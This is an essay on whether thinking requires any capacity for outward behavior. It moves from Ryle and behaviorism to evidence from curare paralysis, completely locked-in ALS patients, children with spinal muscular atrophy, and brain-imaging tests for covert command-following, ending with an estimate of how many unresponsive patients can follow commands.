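# Whether Thinking Requires Any Capacity for Behavior

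## What it means to say that thinking requires behavior

People learn most of what they know about one another's thoughts from speech and action. In the middle of the twentieth century, some philosophers argued that behavior is more than evidence of thought, and that to have a mind is largely to behave, or to be ready to behave, in certain ways. Their critics answered that a creature could think while doing nothing, and perhaps without being able to do anything. The dispute also matters to doctors, who have to decide whether an unresponsive patient is thinking, and to people who test machines, who have to decide what a failed test shows.

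A woman whose muscles no longer respond to her nerves might lie still and add up a column of figures in her head. Her thinking is still connected to behavior in several ways. She spoke and wrote for years, she learned arithmetic by saying and writing sums, and the parts of her brain that would start a sentence may be intact, so that she would give the total if her muscles responded again. A man dreaming that he has missed a train has a stronger connection to behavior, because he will soon wake up and may tell someone about the dream. We can also imagine a being rooted to a rock that watches the clouds and wonders whether it will rain. It has no limbs, no voice and no other way of changing anything around it, and no member of its species has ever moved. (The philosopher Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers are roughly like this.) Nothing about this being is behavioral, unless what goes on inside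 it counts as behavior.

### Thinking and behavior

*Thinking* here covers judging, inferring, remembering, imagining, deliberating and believing. To think is to have states that are about something and that the thinker can accept, doubt or reason from. Some thinking happens in episodes. The woman's addition starts, takes a minute, and would stop if a noise distracted her. But she believes all night that Paris is in France, even when it doesn't cross her mind. Place (1999) points out in *Ryle's Behaviorism* that English grammar marks this difference, because verbs for activities behave differently from verbs for dispositions. We say "she is calculating" but not normally "she is believing that the earth is round."

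Conscious experience, such as the feeling of a toothache or the look of a red wall, is different from both thought and belief. A toothache need not involve a thought, and a person in dreamless sleep keeps her beliefs while feeling nothing. Some arguments in this debate are about pain, some about belief and some about dreams, and a conclusion about one need not apply to the others. For example, a belief could be a kind of readiness to act even if a toothache is not.

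*Outward behavior* means bodily movement, speech or other output that an observer could in principle detect without looking inside the system. This includes a blink or text on a screen, but not blood flow in the brain or a sentence someone says silently to themselves.

*Ability* is harder to define because "can" has many uses. Gilbert Ryle listed several in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), which influenced much of this debate. In one sense, a fish lying inert in the mud can swim because nothing has disabled it. In another, John Doe can swim because he has learned how and not forgotten. The paralyzed woman still knows how to speak, so she can speak in the second sense, but her paralysis means she cannot in the first. The ability claim below uses a strict sense, in which a thinker has an ability only if it could produce the behavior as things stand.

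A *disposition* is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. For example, a brittle glass would shatter if someone struck it. The blow is the *triggering condition* and the shattering is the *manifestation*. Ryle noted that a glass may be brittle without ever shattering. Later philosophers added cases where something blocks the response (a *mask*) or where the object gains or loses the disposition just as it is tested (a *fink*).

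### Five positions

Someone who says that thinking requires behavior may mean any of four things, and a fifth position is the rejection of them all.

| Position | What a thinker must have | A possible thinker that this position rules out and the next one admits |
|---|---|---|
| Performance claim | At some time it actually produces outward behavior that expresses its thought | An animal that notices a hawk moments after birth and could flee, but dies before it has done anything |
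| Ability claim | As things stand, it is able to produce such behavior | The paralyzed woman, if only her nerves stand between her and speech |
| Disposition claim | It is disposed to behave in certain ways, even if something always prevents the behavior | A man who still follows an argument after an injury has destroyed every tendency of his thoughts to issue in action |
| Kind claim | No disposition of its own, provided that its type of state, its species or its history normally goes with behavior | The being on the rock |
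| No-behavior view | Nothing behavioral, whether actual, possible or typical of the kind | (none) |

Read as requirements, these get weaker down the table, with two provisos. First, performance implies ability only when the times match. A patient who recovers and then reports what she was thinking has expressed the thought, but she could not have expressed it when she had it. Second, ability implies a disposition only if being able to do something means that one would do it if one tried. Plenty of people can insult their hosts but have no tendency to. (Ryle put the order the other way round, so that "tends to" implies "can", but he was using "can" more loosely.) Given those provisos, requiring performance implies requiring ability, which implies requiring a disposition. The disposition requirement in turn implies a tie at the level of the kind, because if every thinker must have the disposition,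 then thought as a type goes with behavior. None of these implications holds in reverse, as the examples in the table show.

However, the second half of the kind claim is that the individual needs no disposition of its own. This contradicts the disposition claim, so the two claims cannot both be true in full, even though the requirement in one follows from the requirement in the other.

This order determines how much a case can prove. If people think while wholly paralyzed, the ability claim is false, but the disposition and kind claims could still be true. To establish the no-behavior view, one has to refute even the weakest requirement, and that takes a case like the being on the rock.

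### What kind of requirement

These claims concern what thinking requires, which is a separate question from how we find out that a creature thinks. Behavior could be good evidence of thought without being necessary for it, just as smoke is good evidence of fire even though some fires burn without smoke. A supporter of the no-behavior view can therefore agree that speech and action are our best evidence of thought. For the same reason, a machine's failure in a conversational test such as Alan Turing's does not necessarily show that it does not think.

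Behavior could be required for thinking without being sufficient for it. Ryle held that a sleepwalker, a man in a panic or sometimes even a parrot could produce any single performance by accident. He described a drunk chess player who makes the one move that wrecks his opponent's plan. The spectators put it down to luck if most of his other moves break the rules, he would be unlikely to repeat the move in the same position, and he could not describe the threat he had met. So a clever move is not enough for clever thought, but this leaves open whether there could be clever thought without any moves.

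The claim that thinking requires behavior can also be about the meaning of "think" or about natural law. A bachelor must be unmarried because of what the word means. A human brain must have oxygen in order to think, but nobody could learn that by reflecting on the word "think". If behavior is necessary because of what "think" means, one coherent description of a thinker without behavior refutes the claim, however fanciful the description. It wouldn't refute a claim about natural law, because a being may be easy to describe but impossible to find or build. Actual patients who think without behavior count against both claims, while imagined beings count only against the claim about meaning or closely related claims about what thinking is.

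### Logical behaviorism

*Logical* or *philosophical behaviorism* is the view that ties mind to behavior by meaning. Schlosser, in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, divides it into two theses. The first is that statements about minds can be analyzed into statements about behavior and behavioral dispositions. The second is that being in a mental state consists in having and manifesting such dispositions. Psychological behaviorism is a different doctrine, which began as the rule that psychologists should rely only on observations that others can check.

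As a first attempt at an analysis of belief, Schlosser offers a formula that comes to this:

*S* believes *p* just in case a question about *p* would lead *S* to assert it.

"Just in case" means "if and only if" here, so the formula makes the disposition both necessary and sufficient, which is much stronger than the disposition claim. The formula fails because *S* may believe that *p* but not assert it, out of secrecy or fear or because *S* misunderstands the question. We could add that *S* wants to tell the truth and has understood the question, but wanting and understanding are mental states, and the analysis was supposed to do without them. Replacing "would" with "is disposed to" allows the analysis to count a secretive *S* as a believer again. Schlosser thinks this change misses the deeper problem that a belief's connections with desires are part of what makes it a belief. Philosophers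 have widely taken the circularity of analyzing belief in terms of other mental states to be the most damaging problem for the view.

It may not be fatal. Functionalists, who define mental states by their typical causes and effects, faced the same circle and got out of it by replacing the mental words with variables. For pain, the result runs roughly as follows:

*S* is in pain if and only if there are internal states *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ such that bodily damage tends to cause *x*₁, *x*₁ tends to cause wincing and moaning, *x*₁ tends to cause *x*₂ and *x*₃, and *S* is in *x*₁.

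Here *x*₂ and *x*₃ stand in for the desire to relieve the pain and a belief about how to do it, and no mental term is left on the right-hand side. Schlosser argues that a behaviorist can use the same method by letting the variables pick out the *causal bases* of behavioral dispositions, the inner properties that produce the behavior when the dispositions are triggered. He still rejects behaviorism, partly because he thinks it cannot explain inner speech and mental imagery. In any case, the circularity objection applies to the analysis, so someone can hold that belief requires a disposition to behave while doubting that anyone will ever describe that disposition in non-mental terms.

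### Ryle on belief

Ryle's own account of belief is much looser than the formula. He wrote that some dispositions are single-track. A smoker, for example, is someone prone to smoke in certain conditions. Other dispositions show themselves in indefinitely many ways. A hard object resists deformation, makes a sharp sound when struck and hurts anyone who bumps into it. Ryle put belief in this second group. A man who believes that the ice is dangerously thin tells himself and others so, objects when they deny it, draws conclusions from it, skates warily, shudders, pictures possible disasters and warns other skaters. If he keeps insisting that the ice will bear but calls his children away from the middle of the pond, his conduct shows that he doubts it.

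No single item on such a list is required, and Ryle allowed for lapses. We still say that a man knows French even if he fails to respond to it when he is asleep, drunk or in a panic. So the dreamer's standing beliefs are not a counterexample to Ryle's view.

The paralyzed woman is a harder case for Ryle. He denied that "he knows French" reports a hidden present fact about the man. He called it an "inference-ticket", a licence to predict and explain what the man does. Many later philosophers hold that a disposition has a causal basis, as brittleness has a basis in molecular structure. They can point to something in the woman's brain that makes it true now that she would answer if her nerves worked. Ryle's licence to expect answers seems a poor substitute for such a fact, because she will never give any.

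But Ryle's list also includes things a paralyzed person can do, such as picturing disasters and telling oneself that the ice is thin. He said that exercises of know-how can be "overt or covert", with words spoken aloud or heard in one's head. The disposition claim defined above is about outward behavior, so his account does not strictly commit him to it. The believers he describes have both outward and inward tendencies, and it is unclear what he should say about a creature with only the inward ones.

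### The silent thinker

Dispositions may explain what it is for the woman to believe something, but they do not explain what she is doing while she adds. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle treated silent reasoning as the same activity as reasoning aloud, subject to the same standards, except that doing it silently takes special schooling. Bernard Williams, in *Ryle remembered* in the London Review of Books, judged that Ryle's book did not explain what this silent activity is and left little room for it to exist.

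Ryle was dissatisfied too, and he spent much of his later career on the problem. His usual example was *Le Penseur*, Rodin's sculpture of a man sitting on a rock with his chin in his hand. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* recounts, he wanted to describe what such a man is doing without reducing it to muscular movement or adding a second, hidden process. He did this by showing that one act can be described more or less richly. A statesman who signs a peace treaty writes his surname and ends a war in a single act. Likewise, *Le Penseur* may, on the thinnest description, be murmuring syllables to himself, while on a thicker one he is trying out a line of thought to see whether it leads where he wants to go. His purpose makes the murmuring count as pondering, but it is not a further event alongside the murmuring. The thinker doesn't have to use words, either. An architect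 can think out a plan by moving toy bricks.

This seems partly right, but it does not bring behavior back. Thinly described, the statesman is moving a pen with his hand, but *Le Penseur* is already silent. The only remaining link with outward behavior is through learning, since people reason aloud before they learn to do it in their heads, and this would at most support a kind claim based on the thinker's history. Ryle also suggested counting certain omissions as mental. That might restore a stronger link, because only a creature that could act can refrain from acting, but it would exclude anyone who thinks while unable to move. Williams was harsher about the late essays, calling them "mannered, empty and unconvincing", with strings of adverbs in place of a theory.

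### Whether Ryle was a behaviorist

Readers still disagree about whether Ryle was a behaviorist. In a passage quoted by The Philosophers' Magazine, he wrote that when we credit people with qualities of mind, we are referring to their "overt acts and utterances themselves". He also predicted that readers would "harmlessly" label his book behaviorist, which Place takes as acceptance of the label. Place traces the view to an argument about language. According to this argument, language serves chiefly to tell hearers about things in surroundings they share with the speaker, and children learn basic words by being shown instances. Words for mental states must therefore get their meaning from what both speaker and hearer can observe, which is what people say and do.

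On the other hand, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that Ryle never tried to translate mental statements into behavioral ones. He thought the list of things a believer might do was endless and included acts of imagination. Ryle wrote that he meant to "re-allocate" the facts of mental life, not to deny them, and his last chapter criticizes both behaviorists and Cartesians. Julia Tanney, who defends this reading in her commentary on *The Concept of Mind*, concedes that the book seemed to many readers, and later to Ryle himself, to play down private episodes such as dreams and tunes in the head.

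Tanney's side has the stronger case if "behaviorist" means someone who accepts the analysis that Schlosser describes. On Place's reading, Ryle makes a weaker claim, that our words for the mind depend on public conduct for their meaning. This claim is easier to find in the text, but less follows from it about thinkers. People learn the word "hot" from stoves and bathwater and then apply it correctly to the center of the sun, which nobody will ever touch. In the same way, people could learn "thinks" from talking with their neighbors and find that it is also true of something that never moves.

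## Movement: people who think while paralyzed

### Thinking as small movements

Some psychologists before Ryle held that silent thinking is a kind of movement. John Watson, the leader of the new behaviorist movement in psychology, argued in his 1913 talk *Image and Affection in Behavior* that "there are no centrally initiated processes", meaning that the brain does no thinking on its own. He held that when someone answers a question after a minute's thought, the thinking consists of tiny movements during that minute, mostly in the larynx. He called these movements *implicit behavior*. They count as outward behavior because a good enough instrument could detect them from outside. Watson's theory is a very strict form of the performance claim because it requires movement at the moment of thinking.

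Nobody had a good enough instrument, so Watson relied mostly on an inference from how people come to think silently. Children think aloud, many people later only move their lips, and most adults eventually show nothing. Watson (1920), in *Is Thinking Merely the Action of Language Mechanisms?*, saw no reason to think the process changes its character once it is too small to see. He compared it to leaving a man alone with a cigarette case that has a secret catch. If the man comes out half an hour later with the case open and unmarked, we assume he went on fumbling with it just as he had while we watched.

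Watson also had unpublished results from his colleague Karl Lashley, who recorded people's tongue movements while they whispered a sentence and then while they only thought it. The two tracings had the same shape, though the second was smaller. But if the subject did something else in between, the tracings no longer matched. Watson replied that people can say the same word with many different combinations of muscles. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test with tracings. Even a perfect match wouldn't show whether the tongue movements were the thinking itself or only accompanied it.

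Paralysis is a better test of whether thinking requires movement. Margaret Washburn, another early defender of a motor theory, wrote that whatever interferes with tentative movements "will inhibit all thinking". Watson suggested tying down the fingers and arms of a deaf person who thinks in signs, then giving the person an arithmetic problem. He added that the experimenter would probably also have to restrain the eyes, the head and the muscles between the ribs.

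By 1920, though, Watson had also made his theory harder to refute. He now said that a man "thinks with his whole body", and that someone who has lost a part thinks with whatever is left. This explains how people without a larynx can think. It still seems to predict that thinking will stop in someone who cannot move any voluntary muscle, unless activity in the glands and gut is enough to sustain it. Watson could have avoided this prediction by counting the brain among the remaining parts, but then he would have given up the claim that thought needs movement.

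### The curare experiment

Curare, a South American arrow poison, stops nerves from activating the muscles that move the body. In the 1940s surgeons used it to relax patients, and some doctors thought it might also dull the mind. To find out, the anesthesiologist Scott Smith let his colleagues Brown, Toman and Goodman paralyze him with d-tubocurarine, the drug's active ingredient, while they kept him breathing artificially. The four published the result in 1947 as *The Lack of Cerebral Effects of d-Tubocurarine*.

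Smith received about two and a half times the dose that stops a person's breathing. As the paralysis spread, his colleagues asked him questions, and he signaled his answers with whatever facial muscles still worked, until he could no longer move any of them. When he recovered, he said he had been fully conscious the whole time, and he could describe what people had said and done while he was unable to move. His brain's electrical activity had looked normal throughout.

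This is strong evidence against Watson's original theory, though it comes from one man's later report. Nobody could check what he was thinking during the total paralysis. His accurate memory is also better evidence that he heard and understood what people said than that he reasoned about it. Smith probably understood the speech as he heard it, rather than storing the sounds and making sense of them only once he could move again. He was answering sensibly until his last muscle failed, and it would be odd if his understanding had lapsed just then and come back later without his noticing a gap.

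The experiment doesn't refute every motor theory, because curare acts where nerve meets muscle. Smith's brain could still send commands to move. If thinking consists of preparing movements in the brain, he could have thought normally.

### Patients who cannot signal

Disease can make paralysis permanent. Locked-in syndrome usually follows a stroke that damages the brainstem. Patients with the classic form remain conscious and mentally intact but may be able to communicate only by blinking or moving their eyes up and down, according to *Multidisciplinary rehabilitation and eye tracker-assisted communication in locked-in syndrome* (2026). The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir with his eyes while in this condition. People like Bauby show that a person can think with very little movement, but they still have some capacity for behavior.

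People in the *completely locked-in state* cannot control even their eyes. Most of the patients studied have amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control muscles, and need ventilators to stay alive. Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues (2022) point out in *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* that doctors have no agreed definition of the state. In practice, a patient enters it when nobody can any longer find a way to communicate with them.

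Andrea Kübler and Niels Birbaumer proposed in 2008 that these patients might even stop forming intentions, through a process like *extinction*. In psychology, extinction is the fading of a learned response that no longer brings any reward. For example, a rat that has learned to press a lever for food will eventually stop pressing if the food stops coming. A completely paralyzed patient's intentions to turn her head or ask for water might fade in the same way after long enough, because nothing happens when she forms them.

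Their evidence came from brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into signals that a computer can use. They reviewed the controlled trials and found no completely locked-in patient who had communicated intelligibly through an interface based on electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. This is weak support for the hypothesis, because an interface can fail for many other reasons. ALS sometimes damages the frontal and temporal lobes, patients who can't blink may lose their sight as their corneas dry out, and the tasks can demand more attention than a very ill person can give.

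The hypothesis is also narrower than its nickname, "the extinction of thinking", because it concerns only goal-directed thinking. A person could lose this and still remember her childhood and follow the conversation around her bed. Such a loss would support a claim about natural law, not about the meaning of "thinking".

### Communication after complete paralysis

In 2017 Birbaumer, Ujwal Chaudhary and their colleagues reported that four completely locked-in patients had answered yes-or-no questions through an interface that measured blood oxygen in the brain with infrared light. The journal *PLOS Biology* retracted the paper in 2019, after the German Research Foundation found misconduct in how the team had recorded and reported its data. Birbaumer (2024), in *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!*, still counted the four patients as evidence against extinction, but a retracted study can't support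 that conclusion.

*Long-term use of a neural prosthesis in progressive paralysis* (Okahara, Takano and colleagues, 2018) describes a simpler task. A 37-year-old woman with ALS lay near a flickering light, and the researchers asked her either to attend to it or to ignore it. Attention strengthens the brain's response at the frequency of the flicker, so an electrode at the back of her head could show whether she was complying. She lost all movement six weeks into the 27-month study but kept using the device until the end. Over the whole study she was right in 79% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Electrodes near her eyes detected no movement in time with the task, and their signal stayed below what an eye movement of a fifth of a degree would produce. Her family once asked her, in nine trials, about her choice of a Father's Day present, and all nine answers favored a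 gift box of beer.

However, she had learned to use the device before she lost her last movements, and some supporters of the extinction hypothesis thought such early learning might prevent extinction. Silvoni, Occhigrossi and colleagues (2024) write in *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* that a single patient who learned to communicate through an interface only after becoming completely locked-in would disprove the hypothesis.

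Chaudhary and colleagues' 2022 patient comes close. He was a German man in his thirties with ALS who last communicated by eye movement in February 2019. In March a surgeon implanted two arrays of 64 tiny electrodes in the parts of his brain that control movement. For nearly three months the team asked him to imagine moving his eyes, hands, tongue or feet, but the recordings showed no consistent difference.

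On day 86 the team switched to playing him a tone whose pitch rose and fell with the firing rate of a few of his neurons, and asked him to change it. He did so on the first attempt. By day 98 he could match a target pitch, and the team then let him use a high tone for "yes" and a low one for "no". From day 106 he could spell by accepting or rejecting letters as a synthesized voice read them out.

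Spelling was slow and unreliable. He tried it on 107 days and produced intelligible text on 44 of them, at about one character a minute. Three of the paper's authors judged which text was intelligible, but the messages were so specific that it is hard to see how noise and generous reading could have produced them. In the first three days he correctly spelled his own name and those of his wife and son. Later he asked for goulash soup and then pea soup, invited his son to watch Disney's *Robin Hood*, and asked why the team couldn't leave the system on.

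It is less certain that he was completely paralyzed. When the researchers reexamined the recordings from his eyes, they found slight differences between "yes" and "no" answers even after the eye-movement system had stopped working for him. The differences showed up only over tens of trials and varied from session to session, so he couldn't have used them to communicate. But Chaudhary and colleagues accept that finer measurements might have revealed some voluntary control.

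The more important limit for the extinction hypothesis is that the man had gone only about four months without communicating. He also already knew the speller's layout from his earlier system. Silvoni and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis needs reformulating. Birbaumer goes further and writes that the extinction of thinking "does not take place", but later in the same article he assumes that it partly happens after several years without communication.

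He also describes a woman with ALS whose family had lost contact with her in 2010 and who, some time after his team began working with her in 2012, gave reliable answers through infrared measurements. Her case would be evidence that thinking can survive two years without communication, but it depends on the same contested technique as the retracted study. Birbaumer helped propose the extinction hypothesis and co-wrote all the studies described here that tested it in completely locked-in patients, so an independent replication would be very valuable. Nobody has shown that thinking dies out in paralysis, and in one man it clearly survived for four months.

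### Children who have hardly ever moved

Everyone discussed so far had moved and spoken for years before becoming paralyzed. A motor theorist could say that they were still relying on what they had learned by acting. Birbaumer infers that someone paralyzed since before birth would never learn to think. He suggests that such a person, carried in and out of a house on a stretcher, would never form the idea of a house because she would never have walked into one.

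The closest real cases are children with spinal muscular atrophy type 1, a genetic disease that weakens the muscles from the first months of life. Without treatment, these children never sit up unaided, and most die in infancy unless they have help with breathing. Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues (2021), in *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children*, examined the records of 22 untreated children aged 3 to 11. The children had taken Raven's matrices, a test that involves picking the missing piece of a pattern. The examiner pointed to each option in turn, and the child signaled yes or no by making a sound or moving an eyebrow or the eyes.

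The children's median IQ was 120, and none scored below 100. The correlation between IQ and motor ability was almost exactly zero. The two oldest children, aged 10 and 11, could not speak and scored 3 and 4 out of 64 on the motor scale, yet each had an IQ of 110. Thirteen of the children also took a grammar test, and their median score was average for their age.

These results don't fit well with the idea that a child builds up concepts by acting on things. But the study had no control group, and it left out children who had no way of signaling yes and no, the ones a motor theorist would most expect to do badly. By contrast, *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* (2024) describes two children with the disease who had cognitive difficulties, and cites a Brazilian study in which 12 affected children matched pairs of pictures less well than healthy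 children did. Poor results are hard to interpret, since the disease might affect the brain directly, and a child who can't go anywhere or talk easily also misses a good deal of teaching.

Even the weakest children in Zappa and colleagues' study could signal, and 15 of the 22 drove powered wheelchairs. The study is good evidence that normal intelligence doesn't need anything like a normal history of action. But because all the children had acted a little, it doesn't show whether a child who had never acted would think.

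### Whether spelling through electrodes is behavior

Someone who accepts the ability claim might reply that the German patient could behave, since he could spell. The definition of outward behavior doesn't settle whether his spelling counts, because his family could hear the letters without looking inside anything, but producing them required electrodes in his brain. Spelling is behavior if the equipment is part of how he acts, as a pen is for someone writing, but not if it is an instrument for inspecting his neurons, as a brain scanner is.

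The comparison with the pen seems better to me in one important respect, because he changed the tone on purpose, to get soup. *Prostheses for the will* makes a similar point about brain-controlled cursors and robotic arms, which move because the user forms and carries out an intention.

 

The question may also need a legal answer. In *Brain–Computer Interfaces, Completely Locked-In State in Neurodegenerative Diseases*, Poppe and Elger (2023) discuss whether acting through an interface could satisfy assisted-suicide rules that require patients to take the final step themselves.

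Counting the spelling as behavior doesn't save the ability claim, because the man had no such ability between February and June 2019. The evidence that he was thinking in those months is indirect, since none of the messages that Silvoni and colleagues list describes that time. But he followed a new instruction on the first attempt, and once he could spell, he remembered the layout of the speller and his nickname for Birbaumer. If he hadn't been thinking in those months, his thinking would have had to stop when his eyes failed and start again when someone played him a tone.

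The ability claim looks even stranger in the case of the woman in Okahara and colleagues' study, who used her device in only a few sessions a month and had no way of expressing anything in between. It implies that she stopped thinking each time the researchers removed the electrodes. One could reply that she was still able to communicate between sessions because she would have done so with the device attached, but this replaces the strict sense of "able" with a disposition.

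The ability claim is therefore false, as is Watson's claim that thinking requires movement at the moment of thought. The looser form of the performance claim could still be true, because all these people expressed thoughts at some time in their lives. The kind claim could also be true, because they all belong to a species that normally acts on what it thinks. Whether the disposition claim could be true as well depends on whether paralysis only blocks a person's readiness to speak and move or can destroy it. Smith was clearly still disposed to speak, because he would have answered his colleagues as soon as the drug wore off. This is less obvious for a patient with ALS who has lost the nerve cells needed for speech.

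## Response to command: finding thought in unresponsive patients

The completely locked-in patients had a disease that mainly attacks the nerve cells that control movement, so their doctors had good reason to expect that they were still thinking. Doctors have much less reason to expect this after a severe head injury, a stroke or a cardiac arrest, because the damage that stops a patient from moving may also stop her from thinking. They usually test her understanding by asking her to do something, such as squeeze a hand. If she does nothing, she may not have understood, or she may have understood but been unable to move.

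*Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* (Egawa, Ader and Claassen, 2024) explains that the diagnoses in this area mostly describe behavior. A patient in a *coma* keeps her eyes closed and shows no sign of waking. In a *vegetative state* she opens her eyes and has periods of sleep and wakefulness, but does nothing that suggests awareness. In a *minimally conscious state* she shows definite but inconsistent signs of awareness. Doctors add "minus" if she only does things like following an object with her eyes, and "plus" if she also responds to language.

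### Imagining tennis

In 2006 Adrian Owen and his colleagues tested a woman who was still in a vegetative state six months after a traffic accident. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which shows changes in blood flow to active parts of the brain. They asked her to imagine playing tennis and, at other times, to imagine walking through the rooms of her house. In healthy people, the first task activates the supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movements, and the second activates regions that people use to find their way around. The woman's brain activity followed the same pattern.

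Critics suggested that the words "tennis" and "house" might have set off this activity automatically. Owen, Coleman and colleagues replied in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* (2007) that automatic responses to words last a few seconds and occur in regions that process words. The woman's activity lasted the full 30 seconds of each task, until the cue to rest, and occurred in regions for movement and navigation. They also scanned a healthy volunteer who heard sentences like "The man played tennis" without being told to imagine anything, and found no sustained activity in those regions.

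The length of the response is good evidence, but one volunteer is a very small control group. Two of the critics, Nachev and Husain, wanted proof that the same activity could not occur without the mental act. Owen and colleagues answered that no finite number of experiments could prove this. That is true, but researchers can still measure how often a test is positive when nobody is following a command.

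In a 2010 study, Martin Monti and colleagues gave the same two tasks to 54 patients, and five succeeded. *Consensus on covert awareness* (Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports that two of the five had a diagnosis of vegetative state and three of minimally conscious state. One patient also answered yes-or-no questions about his or her own life by imagining tennis for one answer and the house for the other. Automatic responses to the words can't explain correct answers, because the patient has to choose which of the two to imagine. Choosing correctly requires understanding the question, remembering the fact and keeping the code in mind, which is thinking by any ordinary standard. But researchers have rarely gotten answers this way.

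These patients' condition is usually called *cognitive motor dissociation*. Patients with it don't respond to commands at the bedside, but their brain activity shows a response. When Schnakers and colleagues surveyed experts, 87% accepted the name "covert awareness" and 73% accepted "cognitive motor dissociation". In a separate question, only 34% accepted "covert cognition", although it describes the evidence more closely. Following an instruction is fairly direct evidence of understanding and memory, but concluding that the patient is having experiences requires a further inference.

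### Patients who follow commands but fail the test

The largest study of the condition is Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*. It combines results from 353 adults tested at six centers in several countries between 2006 and 2023. Trained staff examined each patient with a standard behavioral scale. Within a week of that examination, each patient was also given at least one task during fMRI or EEG, such as imagining playing tennis or opening and closing a hand.

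Of the 241 patients who showed no response to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) had a positive brain test. Twenty-eight of these 60 had a diagnosis of coma or vegetative state, so their doctors would have considered them unconscious.

The other 112 patients did follow commands or speak intelligibly at the bedside, but only 43 of them had a positive brain test. The test missed the remaining 69, who had already shown that they could respond. A negative result when the thing tested for is present is called a *false negative*. The test's *sensitivity*, the share of real cases it detects, was therefore 38%.

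The test is harder than squeezing a hand, because a patient in a scanner has to remember the instruction and keep imagining, on and off, for several minutes. Patients' alertness also varies from hour to hour, and the centers set strict thresholds to avoid false positives. In the centers' own trials, which had 5 to 16 healthy volunteers each, between 70% and 100% of the volunteers passed. *Can she hear me?* (Hawkins, 2026) describes a patient who failed an fMRI test, later recovered, and said that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

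Among patients who had both tests, fMRI and EEG agreed hardly more often than expected by chance. This could be because both tests are insensitive and each detects a different few of the real cases, even if every positive result is correct. But it could also be because both tests often give false positives.

### Positive results without a command

Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms*, measured how often EEG tests give false positives. They rebuilt ten published methods of analysis and ran them on ordinary hospital recordings from 974 patients, as if someone had given commands at set times. Every positive result was an error because no one had given any commands.

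Seven of the methods gave positive results in 0% to 6.9% of patients, but the other three did so in 13.8%, 22.2% and 23.3%. These three had similar rates in 730 new patients. In people in a coma after cardiac arrest, their rates ranged from 11.5% to 27.3%.

The method with the 23.3% rate, which Goldfine and colleagues published in 2011, compares the strength of brain rhythms during the task and during rest. To test whether a difference exceeds chance, it has to estimate how much the rhythms vary on their own. It takes several measurements from each command period and treats them as independent. But brain rhythms drift slowly, so measurements from the same few seconds tend to be similar. This is like interviewing five people in each of 20 households and treating them as 100 unrelated people. As a result, the method underestimates the natural variation, and ordinary drift looks like a response.

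Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected this by treating each command period as a single unit. They set the method in advance and tested it on new patients, where the false positive rate fell from 22.9% to 0.8%. In the cardiac arrest patients it fell from 11.5% to 2.4%. The corrected method still detected a response in 93.4% of sessions in which stroke patients alternated between imagining a movement and resting, but it rarely distinguished imagined left-hand movements from imagined right-hand ones. A positive result may therefore show that a patient is engaged in the task but not what she is imagining.

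The other two methods had different faults. Du Bois and colleagues designed one to choose patients for training on a brain-computer interface. It searches through many settings and moments and keeps the best result. Under the other, from Guger and colleagues, a patient passes if at least three of ten predictions are right. Each prediction has a one-in-eight chance of being right by luck, so about 12% of patients would pass by chance. Repeating the test makes a chance pass more likely. When the researchers ran it on seven stretches of each patient's recording, the share of patients with at least one positive result rose from 14% after the first stretch to 63% after the last.

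These figures don't measure the tests' error rates in hospitals. Laboratories may use stricter procedures than the published ones, and second versions of two of the methods, written independently from the same articles, gave quite different results. But no voice gave commands during the recordings. A voice could change a patient's EEG even if she didn't understand it, which would add errors that this study could not find.

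There is also some evidence that positive results aren't pure noise, since they predicted recovery in one study. *The Covert Consciousness Dilemma* (McDonough, 2026) reports that in this 2019 study at Columbia University, 41% of the intensive-care patients with a positive EEG test could look after themselves within a year, compared with 10% of the others. The study's method was also one of the seven with low false-positive rates. But a patient with less brain damage might both recover better and have a more responsive EEG without following any command, so the link with recovery doesn't prove thought.

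### How many unresponsive patients can follow commands

The two kinds of error pull the estimate in opposite directions, and simple algebra can take account of both. Suppose that a share *p* of the unresponsive patients can follow commands covertly. The test is positive for a share *s* of these patients (its sensitivity) and for a share *f* of the rest (its false-positive rate). The share of all unresponsive patients with a positive test, *r*, is then

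*r* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*,

which rearranges to

*p* = (*r* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

In Bodien and colleagues' study, *r* is 60/241, or about 0.249. If the test is as sensitive in these patients as in those who responded at the bedside, *s* is 43/112, or about 0.384. With a false-positive rate of 5%, *p* is 0.199/0.334, or about 60%. The table gives the results for three false-positive rates.

| False-positive rate (*f*) | Estimated share who can follow commands (*p*) | Correct results among the 60 positives | Missed responders among the 181 negatives |
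|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 60 | 96 |
| 5% | 60% | 55 | 88 |
| 20% | 27% | 25 | 40 |

Even in the last row, where most positive results are false, about 40 patients with negative results could follow commands. Egawa and colleagues label unresponsive patients with negative brain tests "true negatives", but the test is too insensitive to justify that label.

A false-positive rate of 20% is probably too high for the study as a whole. Among the unresponsive patients who had only EEG, 13 of 101 were positive. If one in five patients who couldn't follow commands had passed anyway, about 20 or more would have been positive. The false-positive rate could be higher among patients who had both tests, since they had two chances to pass. Bodien and colleagues also cite the flawed 2011 method among those their centers had tried on healthy people, so it may account for some of the positives.

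The assumption of equal sensitivity matters more, and nobody can check it directly. Sensitivity seems to depend on how well a patient is doing. The test was positive for 17 of the 35 patients (49%) who had fully emerged from the minimally conscious state, but for only 26 of the 77 (34%) in the "plus" group. If sensitivity falls further, to 30%, in patients who can't respond at the bedside, and the false-positive rate stays at 5%, the estimate rises from 60% to 80%. But some covert responders may think almost normally and have lost only the connection between thought and movement. If the test detects 70% of them, as it did in the least successful group of healthy volunteers, the estimate falls to 31%.

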